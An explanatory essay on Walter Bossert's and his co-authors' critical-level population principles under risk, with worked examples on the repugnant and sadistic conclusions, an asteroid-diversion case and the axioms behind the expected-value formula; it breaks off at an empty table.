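# Walter Bossert on population principles under uncertainty

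## Comparing populations of different sizes, and what risk adds

Population ethics is the branch of ethics and welfare economics that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Public policy often requires such comparisons. In *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005) give the examples of spending on prenatal care and the design of aid packages for developing countries, both of which can change the size and make-up of a population. These choices also involve risk, since a programme may work or fail, and the number of people who ever live may depend on which. The economist Walter Bossert, with Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson, developed a way to rank such choices. Roughly, it counts each life by how far its lifetime well-being exceeds a fixed level, and then weights the possible results by their probabilities.

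Bossert is an economist at the Université de Montréal. According to EconBiz's *Walter Bossert*, a library catalogue's author page, Bossert took a doctorate at Karlsruhe in 1988, worked at Waterloo in Canada and at Nottingham, and has been a professor in Montréal since 2000. Blackorby and Donaldson developed the central idea before Bossert joined them in the 1990s. Their *Social criteria for evaluating population change* (1984) used social-choice theory, the formal study of how to derive a social ranking from individual interests, to arrive at the class of principles they named critical-level generalized utilitarianism. Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, let birth dates and lengths of life vary along with population size. After a 1996 working paper on a static model, the three published their treatment of risk, *Uncertainty and critical-level population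 principles* (1998). Their 2003 working paper on risk, *Harsanyi's social aggregation theorem*, extends the economist John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism to populations of varying size. Their book *Population Issues in Social Choice Theory, Welfare Economics, and Ethics* (2005) covers the whole subject, including uncertain choices. Bossert later returned to risk with new co-authors, but for a fixed population. Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025), in *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, study principles that give priority to people who turn out badly off.

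### Lifetime utility and the critical level

In this work, an outcome is a complete history of the world, including who ever lives and how well. The three authors are welfarists, meaning they rank outcomes using only the well-being of the people who ever live in them. They also require anonymity, so swapping two people's levels of well-being doesn't change the ranking. An outcome can therefore be treated as a list of numbers, u₁ to uₙ, giving the well-being of each person who ever lives. The length of the list can vary between outcomes.

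Each number is a lifetime utility, which measures how well a person's whole life goes, on a broad account of well-being. Zero marks a neutral life, one that is as good for the person who leads it as a life without any experiences. Lives above zero are worth living and lives below zero are not. This definition of zero rests on a comparison between two lives, not between a life and never existing.

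The critical level is the lifetime utility at which adding a person, with everyone else unaffected, makes the outcome neither better nor worse. It could vary with the size of the existing population or with how well off that population is. Blackorby and colleagues argue for a constant level, written α, mainly because of a condition called existence independence, under which the ranking of two outcomes must not depend on the existence or the utilities of people who fare the same in both. Average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average utility, fails this condition. Whether a child with a lifetime utility of 5 would raise the average depends on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, and it is hard to see why that should affect a decision about having children today.

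With a constant α, critical-level utilitarianism gives an outcome the value

Σ (uᵢ − α),

where the sum runs over everyone who ever lives. Take two populations. In A, two people each have a lifetime utility of 10. In B, six people each have 4.

| | α = 0 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: two people at 10 | 20 | 16 |
| B: six people at 4 | 24 | 12 |
| Better outcome | B | A |

The two outcomes tie at α = 1, and for any higher α the smaller, better-off population ranks higher. The value of α affects the comparison only when A and B differ in size, because otherwise it subtracts the same amount from each side.

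The generalized form replaces utilities with transformed utilities:

Σ [g(uᵢ) − g(α)],

where g is a continuous, increasing function with g(0) = 0. If g is strictly concave, a unit of well-being counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. Suppose that, for utilities at or above zero, g is the square root. Then two people at 9 and 1 do exactly as well as two people at 4 and 4, because 3 + 1 = 2 + 2, even though the first pair has a total of 10 and the second only 8. Ordinary critical-level utilitarianism is the case where g leaves utilities as they are.

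Blackorby and colleagues cite a theorem, proved in the 1998 paper, that only critical-level generalized utilitarian principles satisfy five conditions. These are anonymity, existence independence, continuity (small changes in utilities never make the ranking jump), the strong Pareto principle (if no one in a given population is worse off and someone is better off, the outcome is better) and the existence of at least one critical level. The theorem does not fix the value of α, so zero is allowed.

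### The repugnant conclusion and the case for a positive α

Setting α to zero gives classical utilitarianism, in which only the total matters. The philosopher Derek Parfit objected that this leads to what he called the repugnant conclusion: for any population, however well off, some larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better. For example, ten people at 100 have a total of 1,000, so 1,001 people at 1 would be better. A concave g does not avoid this conclusion, since it only changes how large the second population has to be. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson agree with Parfit that the conclusion is unacceptable.

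The obvious place to look for the fault is Pareto plus, the principle that adding a person whose life is worth living (one with positive lifetime utility) is always an improvement if everyone else's utility stays the same. Sikora proposed it in 1978. Blackorby and colleagues show that the principle is less harmless than it sounds when combined with two assumptions that few people would want to drop. The first is that an equal distribution is at least as good as an unequal one with the same total utility and the same number of people. The second is that, when everyone has the same utility, raising that shared level is an improvement.

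In a numerical example of their argument, ten people start at 100. Adding 1,000 people at 1 is an improvement under Pareto plus. The 1,010 people now have a total of 2,000, an average of about 1.98. Dividing the total equally makes things no worse, and then raising everyone to 2 makes things better. By transitivity, 1,010 people at 2 are better than ten people at 100. The same steps work for any starting population and any low positive level, provided that enough people are added, so the repugnant conclusion follows.

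One can keep Pareto plus and give up the assumption about equality instead. Theodore Sider's "geometrism" does this by giving the most weight to the highest positive utility, less to the next highest, and so on. The resulting principle favours inequality among people whose lives are worth living, so keeping Pareto plus this way does not seem worthwhile. Blackorby and colleagues give up Pareto plus, which under critical-level utilitarianism means choosing a positive α.

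They also think Pareto plus was badly motivated to begin with. The ordinary Pareto principle is easy to justify, since someone is better off and nobody is worse off. They think this justification does not extend to adding a person. People who do not exist have no interests or preferences, so in their view it makes no sense to say that a person gains by coming into existence, even with an excellent life. A patient can gain by surviving a dangerous illness, but the patient exists either way, and survival changes the length of their life. On this view, we can compare how good two outcomes are for a person only if the person is alive in both.

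On this view, a person who comes into existence at −50 loses nothing by it, just as a person who comes into existence at 50 gains nothing. Yet the authors accept the negative expansion principle, under which adding a person whose life is not worth living, with everyone else unaffected, always makes the outcome worse. (Average utilitarianism also violates this principle, since adding someone at −5 raises an average of −10.) They cannot defend the principle as protecting the added person from a loss relative to never existing. They have to defend it as a judgement about which world is socially better, and they do hold that populations can be compared socially even where no individual comparison is possible. But a defender of Pareto plus could present it as a purely social judgement too, so the argument from non-existence removes one reason for Pareto plus without refuting it. The case against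 Pareto plus rests more on the numerical argument above.

With α = 2, each person at 1 contributes −1, so no number of them can outweigh ten people at 100, whose total value is 980. This avoids the repugnant conclusion under the paper's definition. But enough people just above α can still outweigh a few people with much better lives. For example, 981 people at 3 have a total value of 981, which is more than that of the ten. How reassuring this is depends on how good a life at α is, and requiring α to be positive doesn't settle that.

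A positive α also creates a problem, because adding people whose lives are worth living but below α makes an outcome worse. With α = 2, adding four people at 1 changes the total by −4, while adding one person at −1 changes it by −3, so adding the one miserable life is less bad. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion, and someone who finds it worse than the repugnant conclusion has a reason to return to α = 0.

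A positive α does not make it better to end lives that fall below it, because a person who is killed has still lived and still counts in the sum. Blackorby and colleagues work through a case with α = 2 and two living people, whose lifetime utilities are 4 and 1. The value is (4 − 2) + (1 − 2) = 1. If killing the second person would cut that person's lifetime utility to 0, the value would fall to (4 − 2) + (0 − 2) = 0, which is worse. If the second person has not yet come into existence, the alternative is a one-person world with a value of 2, so it is better not to create the life at 1. Blackorby and colleagues insist on lifetime utility because a principle that added up well-being period by period, subtracting a critical level each time, could count an early death as an improvement.

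### States, prospects and people who may never exist

So far each choice has led to one known outcome. To add risk, the authors list a finite number of states, the ways the uncertainty may resolve, each with a known probability pₛ. A prospect assigns one outcome to each state, and the task is to rank prospects. *Population ethics under risk* (2025) shows that well-known population principles, once extended to prospects, run into risky versions of the problems they avoid when there is no risk.

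Ex ante evaluation considers what each person can expect from a prospect before the uncertainty resolves. Ex post evaluation judges the distribution of well-being within each state, then averages those judgements by probability. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two people gets a utility of 10 and which gets 0. Both have an expected utility of 5, so their positions are equal ex ante, but ex post one has 10 and the other has 0. Simply adding utilities gives a value of 10 under either method. If g is the square root, the ex ante value is 2√5, about 4.5, and the ex post value is √10, about 3.2.

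In that example both people live whichever way the coin falls. The difficulty that drives the authors' work arises when this is not so, as in a small prospect from their 2003 paper:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Person 2 | 12 | does not exist |

If the states are equally likely, person 1 has an expected utility of 15. Blackorby and colleagues hold that person 2, who exists only in state 1, has no ex ante utility. In their view, non-existence has no value for a person, positive, negative or zero, so there is nothing to average with the 12 from state 1. They call ex ante assessments "meaningless if an individual is not alive in all possible states". Writing a zero in the empty cell would give person 2 an expected utility of 6, but zero is the value of a neutral life, and person 2 has no life in state 2. Ignoring state 2 would give 12, but then a one-in-two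 chance of existing would have the same value for person 2 as certain existence.

This matters because the usual arguments about social risk lean on ex ante utilities. They use three assumptions in particular.

According to the Bernoulli hypothesis, the value of a prospect to a person is the expected value of that person's lifetime utility. A fair coin toss between lives at 0 and 20 is then exactly as good for someone as a certain life at 10. This claim is stronger than standard expected-utility theory, which requires only that a person's prospects be ranked by the average of some function. That function could be the square root of well-being, in which case the certain life at 10 would be better than the toss.

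Social expected utility is the corresponding assumption that society ranks prospects by the probability-weighted average of some value assigned to their outcomes. It doesn't specify what that value is, so an evaluator who cares about inequality within each state can accept the assumption.

Ex ante Pareto connects the two levels. Under this principle, one prospect is better than another if everyone expects more from it, and two prospects are equally good if everyone expects the same from both.

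All three apply when the population is fixed. When populations vary, Blackorby and colleagues restrict the conditions that involve ex ante utilities to complete prospects, in which everyone who lives in one state lives in all of them. The prospect in the table is not complete, so ex ante Pareto does not apply to it, no matter how clear person 1's expectations are. Ranking it against any other prospect requires deciding what belongs in the empty cell from society's point of view, and they use α for this.

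## How to value a choice when the number of people is uncertain

A life at α adds nothing to the sum, so putting α in an absent person's cell has the same effect as leaving that person out. The calculation then takes five steps.

1. List the states and give each one a probability.
2. For each state, list everyone who ever lives in it and how well each life goes.
3. Choose the function g and the critical level α, and use the same ones for every option.
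4. Within each state, add up g(u) − g(α) over the people who live in that state.
5. Multiply each state's total by its probability and add the results.

In symbols, the value of a prospect is

Σₛ pₛ Σᵢ [g(uᵢₛ) − g(α)],

where uᵢₛ is person i's lifetime utility in state s, and the inner sum runs only over people who live in that state. Spears and Zuber (2021), in *Foundations of Utilitarianism under Risk and Variable Population*, call this rule expected critical-level generalized utilitarianism and trace it to the 1998 paper by Bossert and colleagues. The examples below leave utilities untransformed. A concave g would change the figures but not the steps.

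### Two routes to the same number

This example reuses the small prospect from the 2003 paper, in which person 2 lives only in state 1. Here the states are equally likely and α is 5. Each cell below shows what a person adds to the value of a state.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Average over states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 20 − 5 = 15 | 10 |
| Person 2 | 12 − 5 = 7 | nothing | 3.5 |
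| Total | 12 | 15 | 13.5 |

The five steps follow the bottom row: state 1 is worth 12, state 2 is worth 15, and their average is 13.5. One can also work down the last column, one possible person at a time. Person 1 is certain to live and has an expected wellbeing of 15, which is 10 above the critical level. Person 2 has a one-in-two chance of living and would be 7 above the critical level, which adds 3.5. The total is again 13.5, because the order of adding over people and averaging over states does not matter.

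Written out, the second route is

Σᵢ πᵢ (Eᵢ − g(α)),

where πᵢ is the probability that person i ever lives and Eᵢ is the average of g(u) over the states in which that person lives, weighted by their probabilities. Bossert and colleagues give both readings in the 1998 paper and present them as equivalent. For someone like person 2, Eᵢ is only a step in the arithmetic, not a measure of what the prospect is worth to that person.

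The person-by-person route is useful when a policy changes someone's chance of existing. In a 2019 draft of *Population ethics under risk*, the Stockholm philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Orri Stefánsson give the example of childcare becoming more expensive, so that some couples will have a child only if they find well-paid jobs. Suppose a couple has an even chance of finding such jobs, and their child would have a lifetime utility of 40 if they do and 30 if they don't. If the critical level α is 5, then with cheap childcare the child exists either way and adds 35 − 5 = 30. With expensive childcare, the child exists only if the couple finds well-paid jobs, and adds ½ × (40 − 5) = 17.5. The child's average utility, given that it exists, rises from 35 to 40, but the value falls by 12.5 because the policy removes an even chance of a life at 30, which is well above the critical level.

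The state-by-state route is usually easier for large populations because it doesn't require identifying the same person across states. Suppose a couple will certainly have one child at level 12, but which of two possible children they have depends on the state. Each possible child has a one-in-two chance of existing and adds 3.5, for a total of 7, the same as one child who is certain to exist at that level.

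Spears and Zuber consider two possible people, one who would have a utility of 2 and another who would have a utility of 1. We can give one of them a one-in-two chance of living and the other a one-in-four chance. Under the formula, it is better to give the higher chance to the person who would have the better life. The gain is ¼ × [g(2) − g(1)], and α drops out because the expected number of people is the same either way. Spears and Zuber also point out that the rule is neutral towards risk in population size, so ten billion lives at some level are as good as an even chance of five or fifteen billion lives at that level.

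### Filling the empty cell wrongly

Writing 0 for person 2 in state 2 would be a mistake, because person 2 does not exist in that state. The critical level of 5 would be deducted for a life that nobody leads, so the cell would contribute 0 − 5 = −5. This would lower the value of state 2 from 15 to 10 and the value of the prospect from 13.5 to 11.

This mistake matters more than the small difference suggests. Suppose an analyst lists everyone who might exist under any option, enters 0 wherever a person is absent, and then subtracts α for every name on the list, in every state and under every option. The total subtracted is always the same, so it cannot affect the ranking. Even if the analyst believes that α is 5 or 15, the options are ranked as they would be under classical utilitarianism, where α = 0. The mistake is harmless when α really is 0, which may be why it is easy to make.

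Another mistake is to leave out the probability of existence. Person 1 is 10 above the critical level and person 2, when alive, is 7 above it. Adding these without that probability gives 17, which would be right if person 2 were certain to live at 12.

### The asteroid

Blackorby and colleagues apply the rule to a larger case in the 2003 paper. In 2100, astronomers discover that an asteroid will destroy all life on Earth unless people divert it. An international programme to do so would be very expensive and would have only an even chance of working.

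| | People | Average lifetime utility |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 billion | 50 |
| Act and succeed | 20 billion | 40 |
| Act and fail | 10 billion | 35 |

With untransformed utilities, averages and headcounts are enough, because only the totals matter. Earlier generations can stay out of the table, since their lives are the same under every option. In billions, doing nothing is worth 10(50 − α) = 500 − 10α. Acting is worth

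½ × 20(40 − α) + ½ × 10(35 − α) = 575 − 15α.

Acting is better only if 75 > 5α, that is, if α < 15. Acting has the higher expected total utility, but it also adds five billion expected lives, and the critical level α is subtracted for each of them.

The even odds are only an assumption, so it is worth letting the programme succeed with any probability q. Acting is then better when

q × 20(40 − α) + (1 − q) × 10(35 − α) > 10(50 − α),

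which simplifies to α < 45 − 15/q.

If the programme fails, each of the first ten billion people has 35 instead of 50, a loss of 15. If it succeeds, total utility is 800 instead of 350, and the difference of 450 amounts to 45 for each of the ten billion additional people. The table is consistent with the first ten billion having 35 whether or not the programme works, and a further ten billion living at 45 if it does. The condition can be rearranged as q(45 − α) > 15. For each pair of one present and one future person, the probability that the future person will live, multiplied by the amount by which that person's utility exceeds α, must be greater than the present person's certain loss.

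| α | Smallest chance of success that makes acting no worse |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 3 |
| 5 | 3 in 8 |
| 15 | 1 in 2 |
| 25 | 3 in 4 |
| 30 | certainty |

The choice depends heavily on the critical level, α. Someone who sets α at 0 would try to save the planet if the odds of success were slightly better than one in three. With α above 30, they would let the asteroid hit even if the programme were certain to work, although the people it saved would have lives nearly as good as those of the present generation. If the chance of success is below one in three, no α of zero or more supports acting. A rule based only on average utility would always favour letting the asteroid hit on these figures, since even a successful programme lowers the average from 50 to 40.

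Multiplying the expected population by the expected average utility minus α gives the wrong answer in this case. If the government acts, the expected population is 15 billion and the expected average utility is 37.5, halfway between 40 and 35. The product is 15(37.5 − α) = 562.5 − 15α, which exceeds the value of doing nothing only if α < 12.5. With α = 14, the programme therefore appears worse than doing nothing (352.5 against 360), but the correct calculation shows that it is better (365 against 360).

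The shortcut fails because the state with the higher average utility also has twice as many people, and averaging over states gives those people too little weight. The correct average utility per expected life is 575/15, about 38.3. Multiplying the two averages undervalues any policy whose success brings both more people and better lives, and overvalues one whose success brings more people but worse lives.

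### Lives between zero and α

The asteroid case suggests that a high critical level has a serious drawback. A low one has a drawback too, because it leads to the repugnant conclusion even under risk. With α = 0, for any prospect in which everyone is sure to live very well, there is a better one in which a huge population has lives barely worth living in every state.

Suppose, then, that α is 15. Lives barely worth living are well below this critical level, but the principle also has an awkward result for single births. A one-in-ten chance of adding a person at −20 changes the total by 0.1 × (−20 − 15) = −3.5. The certain addition of a person at 11, whose life is worth living, changes it by 11 − 15 = −4. The principle therefore ranks the chance of the bad life above the certainty of the good one.

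Critical-level utilitarianism does not count the chance of a bad life as an improvement. Arrhenius and Stefánsson's draft compares two prospects for Ann. In the first, she lives at −100 for certain. In the second, she lives at −100 in one state and never exists in the other. The rule ranks the second prospect higher for any non-negative α. The problem arises only when the rule compares the chance of a bad life with the addition of a life that is worth living but is below α.

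Without risk, adding one bad life can never be better than adding one good life. Adding a life below zero lowers the value of a population by more than α, while adding a life above zero lowers it by less than α, if at all. The sadistic conclusion therefore arises only when the good lives that could be added outnumber the bad ones. With risk, a single life on each side is enough, because a one-in-ten chance of adding a life counts as a tenth of a life.

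A defender of the principle could reply that this is the old objection with probabilities added, so anyone who has already accepted the version without risk has no new reason to worry. That seems logically right. But the risky version is closer to choices that people actually face, because having a child carries a small risk of a very bad life, while few decisions resemble a choice between adding many good lives and adding a few bad ones.

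Lowering α slightly would fix this pair. At α = 14, the chance of the bad life lowers the value by 3.4 and the certain good life lowers it by 3, so the ranking reverses. But every positive α has the same problem with other pairs. With α = 5, adding a life at 4 for certain lowers the value by 1, while a one-in-thirty chance of a life at −20 lowers it by about 0.83. *Revisiting variable value population principles* describes the conflict between avoiding the repugnant conclusion and avoiding the sadistic one as well known.

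### Whether risk makes the conflict easier

Real policies hardly ever have certain results, so one might hope that a good theory of risky choices could do without a solution to the paradoxes about certain ones. In the published version of *Population ethics under risk*, Arrhenius and Stefánsson show that this hope fails. They begin with three conditions that cannot all hold when outcomes are certain:

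- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same utility, which is higher than anyone's in the second, then the first is better.
- Quantity: enough additional people can always make up for a slight drop in utility.
- Quality: some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, of lives barely worth living.

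Quality conflicts with Quantity and Egalitarian Dominance. Quantity implies that if everyone in the excellent population that Quality describes had slightly lower utility, adding enough people would make up for the loss. Repeating this step leads to a population whose lives are barely worth living but which is at least as good as the first. If everyone in that population then gains a tiny amount of utility, Egalitarian Dominance implies that the result is better still. A population of lives barely worth living is therefore better than the excellent one, which contradicts Quality.

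The contradiction extends to risk if we add state-wise dominance, which says that one prospect is better than another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some state that could occur. Suppose each prospect is a coin toss in which heads always leads to the same population and tails leads to one of the populations in the chain. Dominance then ranks the prospects in the same way as their tails populations, so the contradiction returns. Arrhenius and Stefánsson prove more generally that if no ranking of populations can satisfy a set of conditions when outcomes are certain, no ranking of risky prospects can satisfy them once dominance is added.

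The five-step rule satisfies dominance, because a prospect that is better in every state also has a higher average. It must therefore violate one of the three conditions, and α determines which. If α = 0, the rule violates Quality. If α lies above the range of lives barely worth living, it satisfies Quality but violates Quantity, because no number of people just below α can make up for one person just above it.

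Risk also creates a new problem, which the authors call the Risky Repugnant Conclusion. With α still at 15, ten billion people at 50 for certain are worth 350, counting people in billions. Compare a gamble with a 99% chance of 100 billion people at 1 and a 1% chance of five trillion people at 50. The likely result is worth −1,400 and the unlikely one 175,000, so the gamble is worth 0.99 × (−1,400) + 0.01 × 175,000 = 364. The gamble is therefore better under the rule, although it will almost certainly lead to the kind of population that a positive α was meant to rule out.

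Classical utilitarianism, which sets α = 0, has a similar problem. Ten billion people at 50 are worth 500 billion. A gamble with a 99% chance of ten billion people at −50 and a 1% chance of 100 trillion people at 1 is worth more, at −495 + 1,000 = 505 billion. A positive α gives some protection, because only lives above α can then make the gamble better, which rules out lives at 1 if α is at least 1.

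Arrhenius and Stefánsson trace both results to a theorem. If the value of a population has no upper limit, and a prospect's value is the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes, then a small chance of something good enough can outweigh a near-certainty of something terrible. The theorem isn't specific to populations, and they accept that expected utility theory is responsible for much of the problem. These gambles are therefore weak evidence for choosing one α over another, but they do show that a positive α rules out the repugnant conclusion only when there is no chance of a sufficiently good outcome to offset it.

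One way to avoid these gambles is to put an upper limit on value. The authors say they are sceptical of theories that do this, but grant that their results give some reason to reconsider. For the critical-level rule, limiting population size alone would not be enough, because individual utilities could still rise without bound. Limiting both would make the gambles less extreme but would not remove them. If no outcome could be better than a trillion people at utility 50, the rule would still rank a 5% chance of that outcome and a 95% chance of 100 billion people at 1 above the certain ten billion at 50.

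## Which assumptions justify the formula

The five-step rule combines a method for valuing populations under certainty with a method for averaging over states. The five conditions set out at the start (anonymity, existence independence, continuity, strong Pareto and the existence of a critical level) support only the method for valuing populations. An evaluator could accept all of the rule's rankings under certainty and still be averse to risk in the total.

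The 1998 paper by Bossert and colleagues addresses this gap by ranking lotteries, which attach probabilities directly to outcomes without mentioning states. Spears and Zuber restate its Theorem 3, which adds social expected utility to the five conditions. Under these assumptions, the value of a lottery is the expected value of

ϕ(Σ [g(uᵢ) − g(α)]),

where ϕ is a continuous, increasing function with ϕ(0) = 0. The theorem says nothing more about the shape of ϕ.

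ϕ affects the ranking only when there is risk, because an increasing function leaves certain totals in the same order. Suppose one option is certain to produce ten people, each with utility 2 above α, for a total of 20 (leaving utilities untransformed). The alternative is an even chance of five or fifteen such people, with totals of 10 and 30. The two options tie if ϕ is linear, but if ϕ(x) = 1 − e^(−x/10), the certain option has a value of 0.865 and the gamble has an expected value of 0.791.

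This curved ϕ has some appeal because it never rises above 1. It therefore supplies the upper limit on value that Arrhenius and Stefánsson thought might be worth reconsidering, without changing any ranking of certain outcomes. But it can rank one prospect below another even when everyone expects more from the first. Suppose that α is 0 and the same ten people live whatever happens. In one prospect, a coin toss gives all of them 0 or all of them 4, so each expects 2. In the other, each gets 1.9 for certain. Under the curved ϕ, the first is worth 0.49 and the second 0.85.

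Ruling out a curved ϕ therefore requires a further assumption. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, describe the 1998 result as resting on social expected utility together with either individual expected utility or independence from the utilities of unconcerned people.

### Filling in the people who are absent

The 2003 paper by Blackorby and colleagues starts instead from individuals' expectations and is modelled on Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. Harsanyi showed, roughly, that if individuals and society all follow expected-utility theory, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society's ranking follows a weighted sum of individual utilities. The 2003 version ranks prospects, holding the probabilities fixed and letting people's utilities vary, so it can use the ordinary anonymity condition to get equal weights.

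The proof begins with complete prospects for a fixed group of people. The Bernoulli hypothesis holds, so expected lifetime utility measures what a prospect is worth to each person, and society's ranking of two prospects depends only on these expected utilities. Social expected utility then has a surprisingly strong consequence. Here are four prospects for two people, with two equally likely states:

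| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (7, 8) | (1, −8) | (4, 0) |
| Second | (1, 12) | (1, −8) | (1, 2) |
| Third | (7, 8) | (1, 12) | (4, 10) |
| Fourth | (1, 12) | (1, 12) | (1, 12) |

The first two prospects are identical in state 2, so their ranking depends only on how (7, 8) compares with (1, 12) in state 1. The same is true of the last two. Society must therefore rank (4, 0) against (1, 2) in the same way as (4, 10) against (1, 12). Raising the second person's expected utility by 10 on both sides does not affect the ranking, and the construction works for any other change that is the same on both sides.

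Anonymity now implies that only the total matters. Suppose (4, 0) were better than (2, 2). If we take 2 from the first person and give 2 to the second on both sides, it follows that (2, 2) is better than (0, 4). But (0, 4) is as good as (4, 0) by anonymity, so (2, 2) would be better than (4, 0), which contradicts the supposition. Supposing that (4, 0) is worse leads to a similar contradiction, so the two are equally good. A higher total is better provided that raising an equally shared level is an improvement. Neither ϕ nor g can then be curved, so this route leads to untransformed critical-level utilitarianism.

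None of this yet applies to a prospect in which someone may never exist. For that, Blackorby and colleagues assume a critical-level population principle. It says that there is a single non-negative level, here α, such that filling in an absent person at α in any state leaves the prospect's ranking against every other prospect unchanged. Take the small prospect from before, in which person 2 lives only in state 1, and compare it with a prospect in which one person is certain to live at 18. With α = 5, both can be completed:

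| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small prospect, person 1 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Small prospect, person 2 | 12 | 5 (filled in) | 8.5 |
| Alternative, person 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Alternative, person 2 | 5 (filled in) | 5 (filled in) | 5 |

The alternative needed a second person in both states so that the two prospects would have the same number of people. If the prospects had contained different people, anonymity would have let us treat them as the same. Both prospects are now complete, so the utilitarian sum applies, and the small prospect ranks higher, with 23.5 against 23. Subtracting α once for each of the two people in each prospect gives 13.5 and 13, the same values as the five-step rule.

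The general proof of Theorem 7 follows the same steps. If each completed prospect has N people, its total expected utility exceeds the value in the formula by Nα, whatever was filled in and where. This difference is the same for both prospects, so it cancels when they are compared. The 8.5 in the table belongs only to the completed prospect, so the authors can use it without giving up their view of non-existence.

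### Letting the critical level vary

This proof relies heavily on the critical-level principle, which assumes that α does not depend on how many people already exist or how well off they are. Theorem 8 relaxes this assumption by letting the critical level in each state be any non-negative function of the number and utilities of the people alive in that state. However, the other conditions rule out most of this freedom.

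To see why, suppose the critical level were the square root of the existing average (for averages of zero or more). One person faces either an even chance of 0 or 16, or 8 for certain, and the two prospects are equally good. Now add a second person at the critical level in every state, which by definition makes no state better or worse. The newcomer gets 0 or 4 in the gamble, for an expected utility of 2, and √8, about 2.8, in the certain case. The first person's expected utility is 8 either way, so the certain prospect now has the higher total and must be better, yet the two are supposed to be equally good.

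To avoid such contradictions, the average of the critical levels must always equal the critical level at the average utilities. This holds only if the critical level is a straight-line function of average utility. Because utilities can be arbitrarily low, a line with any slope would eventually make the critical level negative, which would violate the axiom. The slope must therefore be zero, so critical levels may depend on the number of people but not on how well off they are.

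Only the ban on negative critical levels rules out average utilitarianism. Its critical level is the average utility of the people who already exist. That average is a linear function of their utilities, so it passes the first test, but it can be negative. Someone who accepts negative critical levels therefore has no reason here to reject average utilitarianism.

The surviving rules value a prospect at

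Σₛ pₛ [Σᵢ uᵢₛ − A(nₛ)],

where nₛ is the number of people who live in state s and A(n) adds up the critical levels for each successive person. A rule in this family might set the level at 0 until ten billion people have lived and at 10 after that. Whether a new life at 5 makes things better then depends on how many people lived in the past, which existence independence forbids. The 1998 theorem derives a constant α from that condition but leaves ϕ open, while the 2003 paper pins down ϕ but has to assume that α is constant.

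Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson returned to the subject in *Variable-population extensions of social aggregation theorems* (2007). A database record for the working paper by Blackorby and colleagues lists this article among the works that cite the paper, which suggests that it is a separate article rather than the paper's published version.

### Three other sets of axioms

Spears and Zuber look for ways to derive the formula without fixing g, so that an evaluator can give priority to the worse off. Their three theorems all assume strong Pareto, anonymity, continuity, social expected utility and the existence of at least one critical level, and each adds different axioms.

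The first theorem adds a single axiom, no leveling down for probabilistic lives, under which a higher chance of existing should go to the person who would have the better life. An example with three people, each with a one-in-three chance of living, shows how the axiom settles the shape of ϕ. In the first lottery, either all three live or none do. In the second, exactly one lives. Suppose society preferred the first lottery. We could alter the second by moving a small part of one person's chance of living to a new person with a slightly better life. If the part were small enough, society would still prefer the first lottery. But the axiom requires society to prefer the altered lottery, because its individual chances differ from those in the first only by the shift to a better life. Society therefore cannot prefer the first lottery, and a similar argument shows that it cannot prefer the second.

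ϕ must therefore satisfy ϕ(a + b) = ϕ(a) + ϕ(b), which makes it linear. The curved function above fails this condition because two totals of 10 in separate states count for 0.632 each, or 1.264 together, but a total of 20 in one state counts for only 0.865. Spears and Zuber offer the axiom as a way around disputed assumptions, but it is less neutral than it looks. It makes the evaluation depend on each person's chance of living and level of utility, but not on who would live alongside whom, so anyone who cares about that has a reason to reject it.

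The second theorem extends existence independence to risk. If some people are certain to live, at the same levels in every state and under both options, removing them must not change the ranking. The case for this is strong, since it covers at least the dead, whose lifetime utilities are no longer uncertain. This requirement rules out many shapes of ϕ. With a square-root ϕ, for example, a certain total of 2.5 is better than an even chance of 0 or 9 (1.58 against 1.5). If we add one person who is sure to live at 16 above α, the gamble becomes better (4.5 against 4.3).

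But the exponential ϕ passes this test, because adding a fixed amount to every total only rescales its values. Spears and Zuber therefore need a second axiom, risk neutrality in population size. Under this axiom, when everyone who might live would have the same utility, only the expected number of people matters. This rules out the exponential, which ranks ten people for certain above an even chance of five or fifteen. In the published version, Spears and Zuber note that a stronger form of the axiom, which allows different people to have different fixed utilities, would make the independence axiom unnecessary.

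The third theorem is the closest to Harsanyi's. Its main axiom, individual dominance, requires society to favour an option for the whole group if it would favour that option for each person were that person the only one alive. The axiom doesn't depend on people's own attitudes to risk. Even combined with risk neutrality, it doesn't determine how to treat population size, because mixtures of average and critical-level utilitarianism satisfy both conditions. Spears and Zuber therefore have to add either a constant critical level for outcomes without risk or an axiom that implies one.

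### From dominance to expected value

All of these arguments assume that society ranks risky options by expected value. Gustafsson and colleagues derive that assumption from weaker ones. They assume that any two riskless outcomes can be compared, but not that any two risky prospects can. They also assume anonymity, continuity and a modest condition on population size, but only for riskless outcomes. The population condition is that there is some level of wellbeing such that, if everyone is at that level, adding another person at the same level leaves the outcome equally good.

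Two dominance conditions complete the justification. The first is statewise dominance, which the five-step rule already satisfies. The second concerns people who are sure to exist. If reshuffling their utilities across equally likely states, in the same way for all of them, makes one prospect at least as good as another for each of them in every state, then the first prospect is at least as good overall, provided that nothing changes for anyone who might not exist.

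In their example, there are two equally likely states. Bob lives in both, while Ann lives at 1 in one and does not exist in the other. Under the first prospect, Bob has 1 when Ann is alive and 7 when she isn't. Under the second, Bob has 9 and 1. Swapping Bob's results in the first prospect gives 7 and 1, so the second prospect is better for Bob in one state and equally good in the other. Ann's position is the same under both, so the second prospect is better. But expected average utility is higher under the first, at 4 compared with 3.

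The small prospect can show how averaging follows from this. First, let a new person 3 take over the life at 20 in state 2, which anonymity allows. Then add person 3 at α = 5 in state 1, which makes no difference. (A fixed critical level for every population follows from the axioms.) Person 3 is now sure to exist, so we can swap the two results:

| | State 1, before | State 2, before | State 1, after | State 2, after |
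|---|---|---|---|---|
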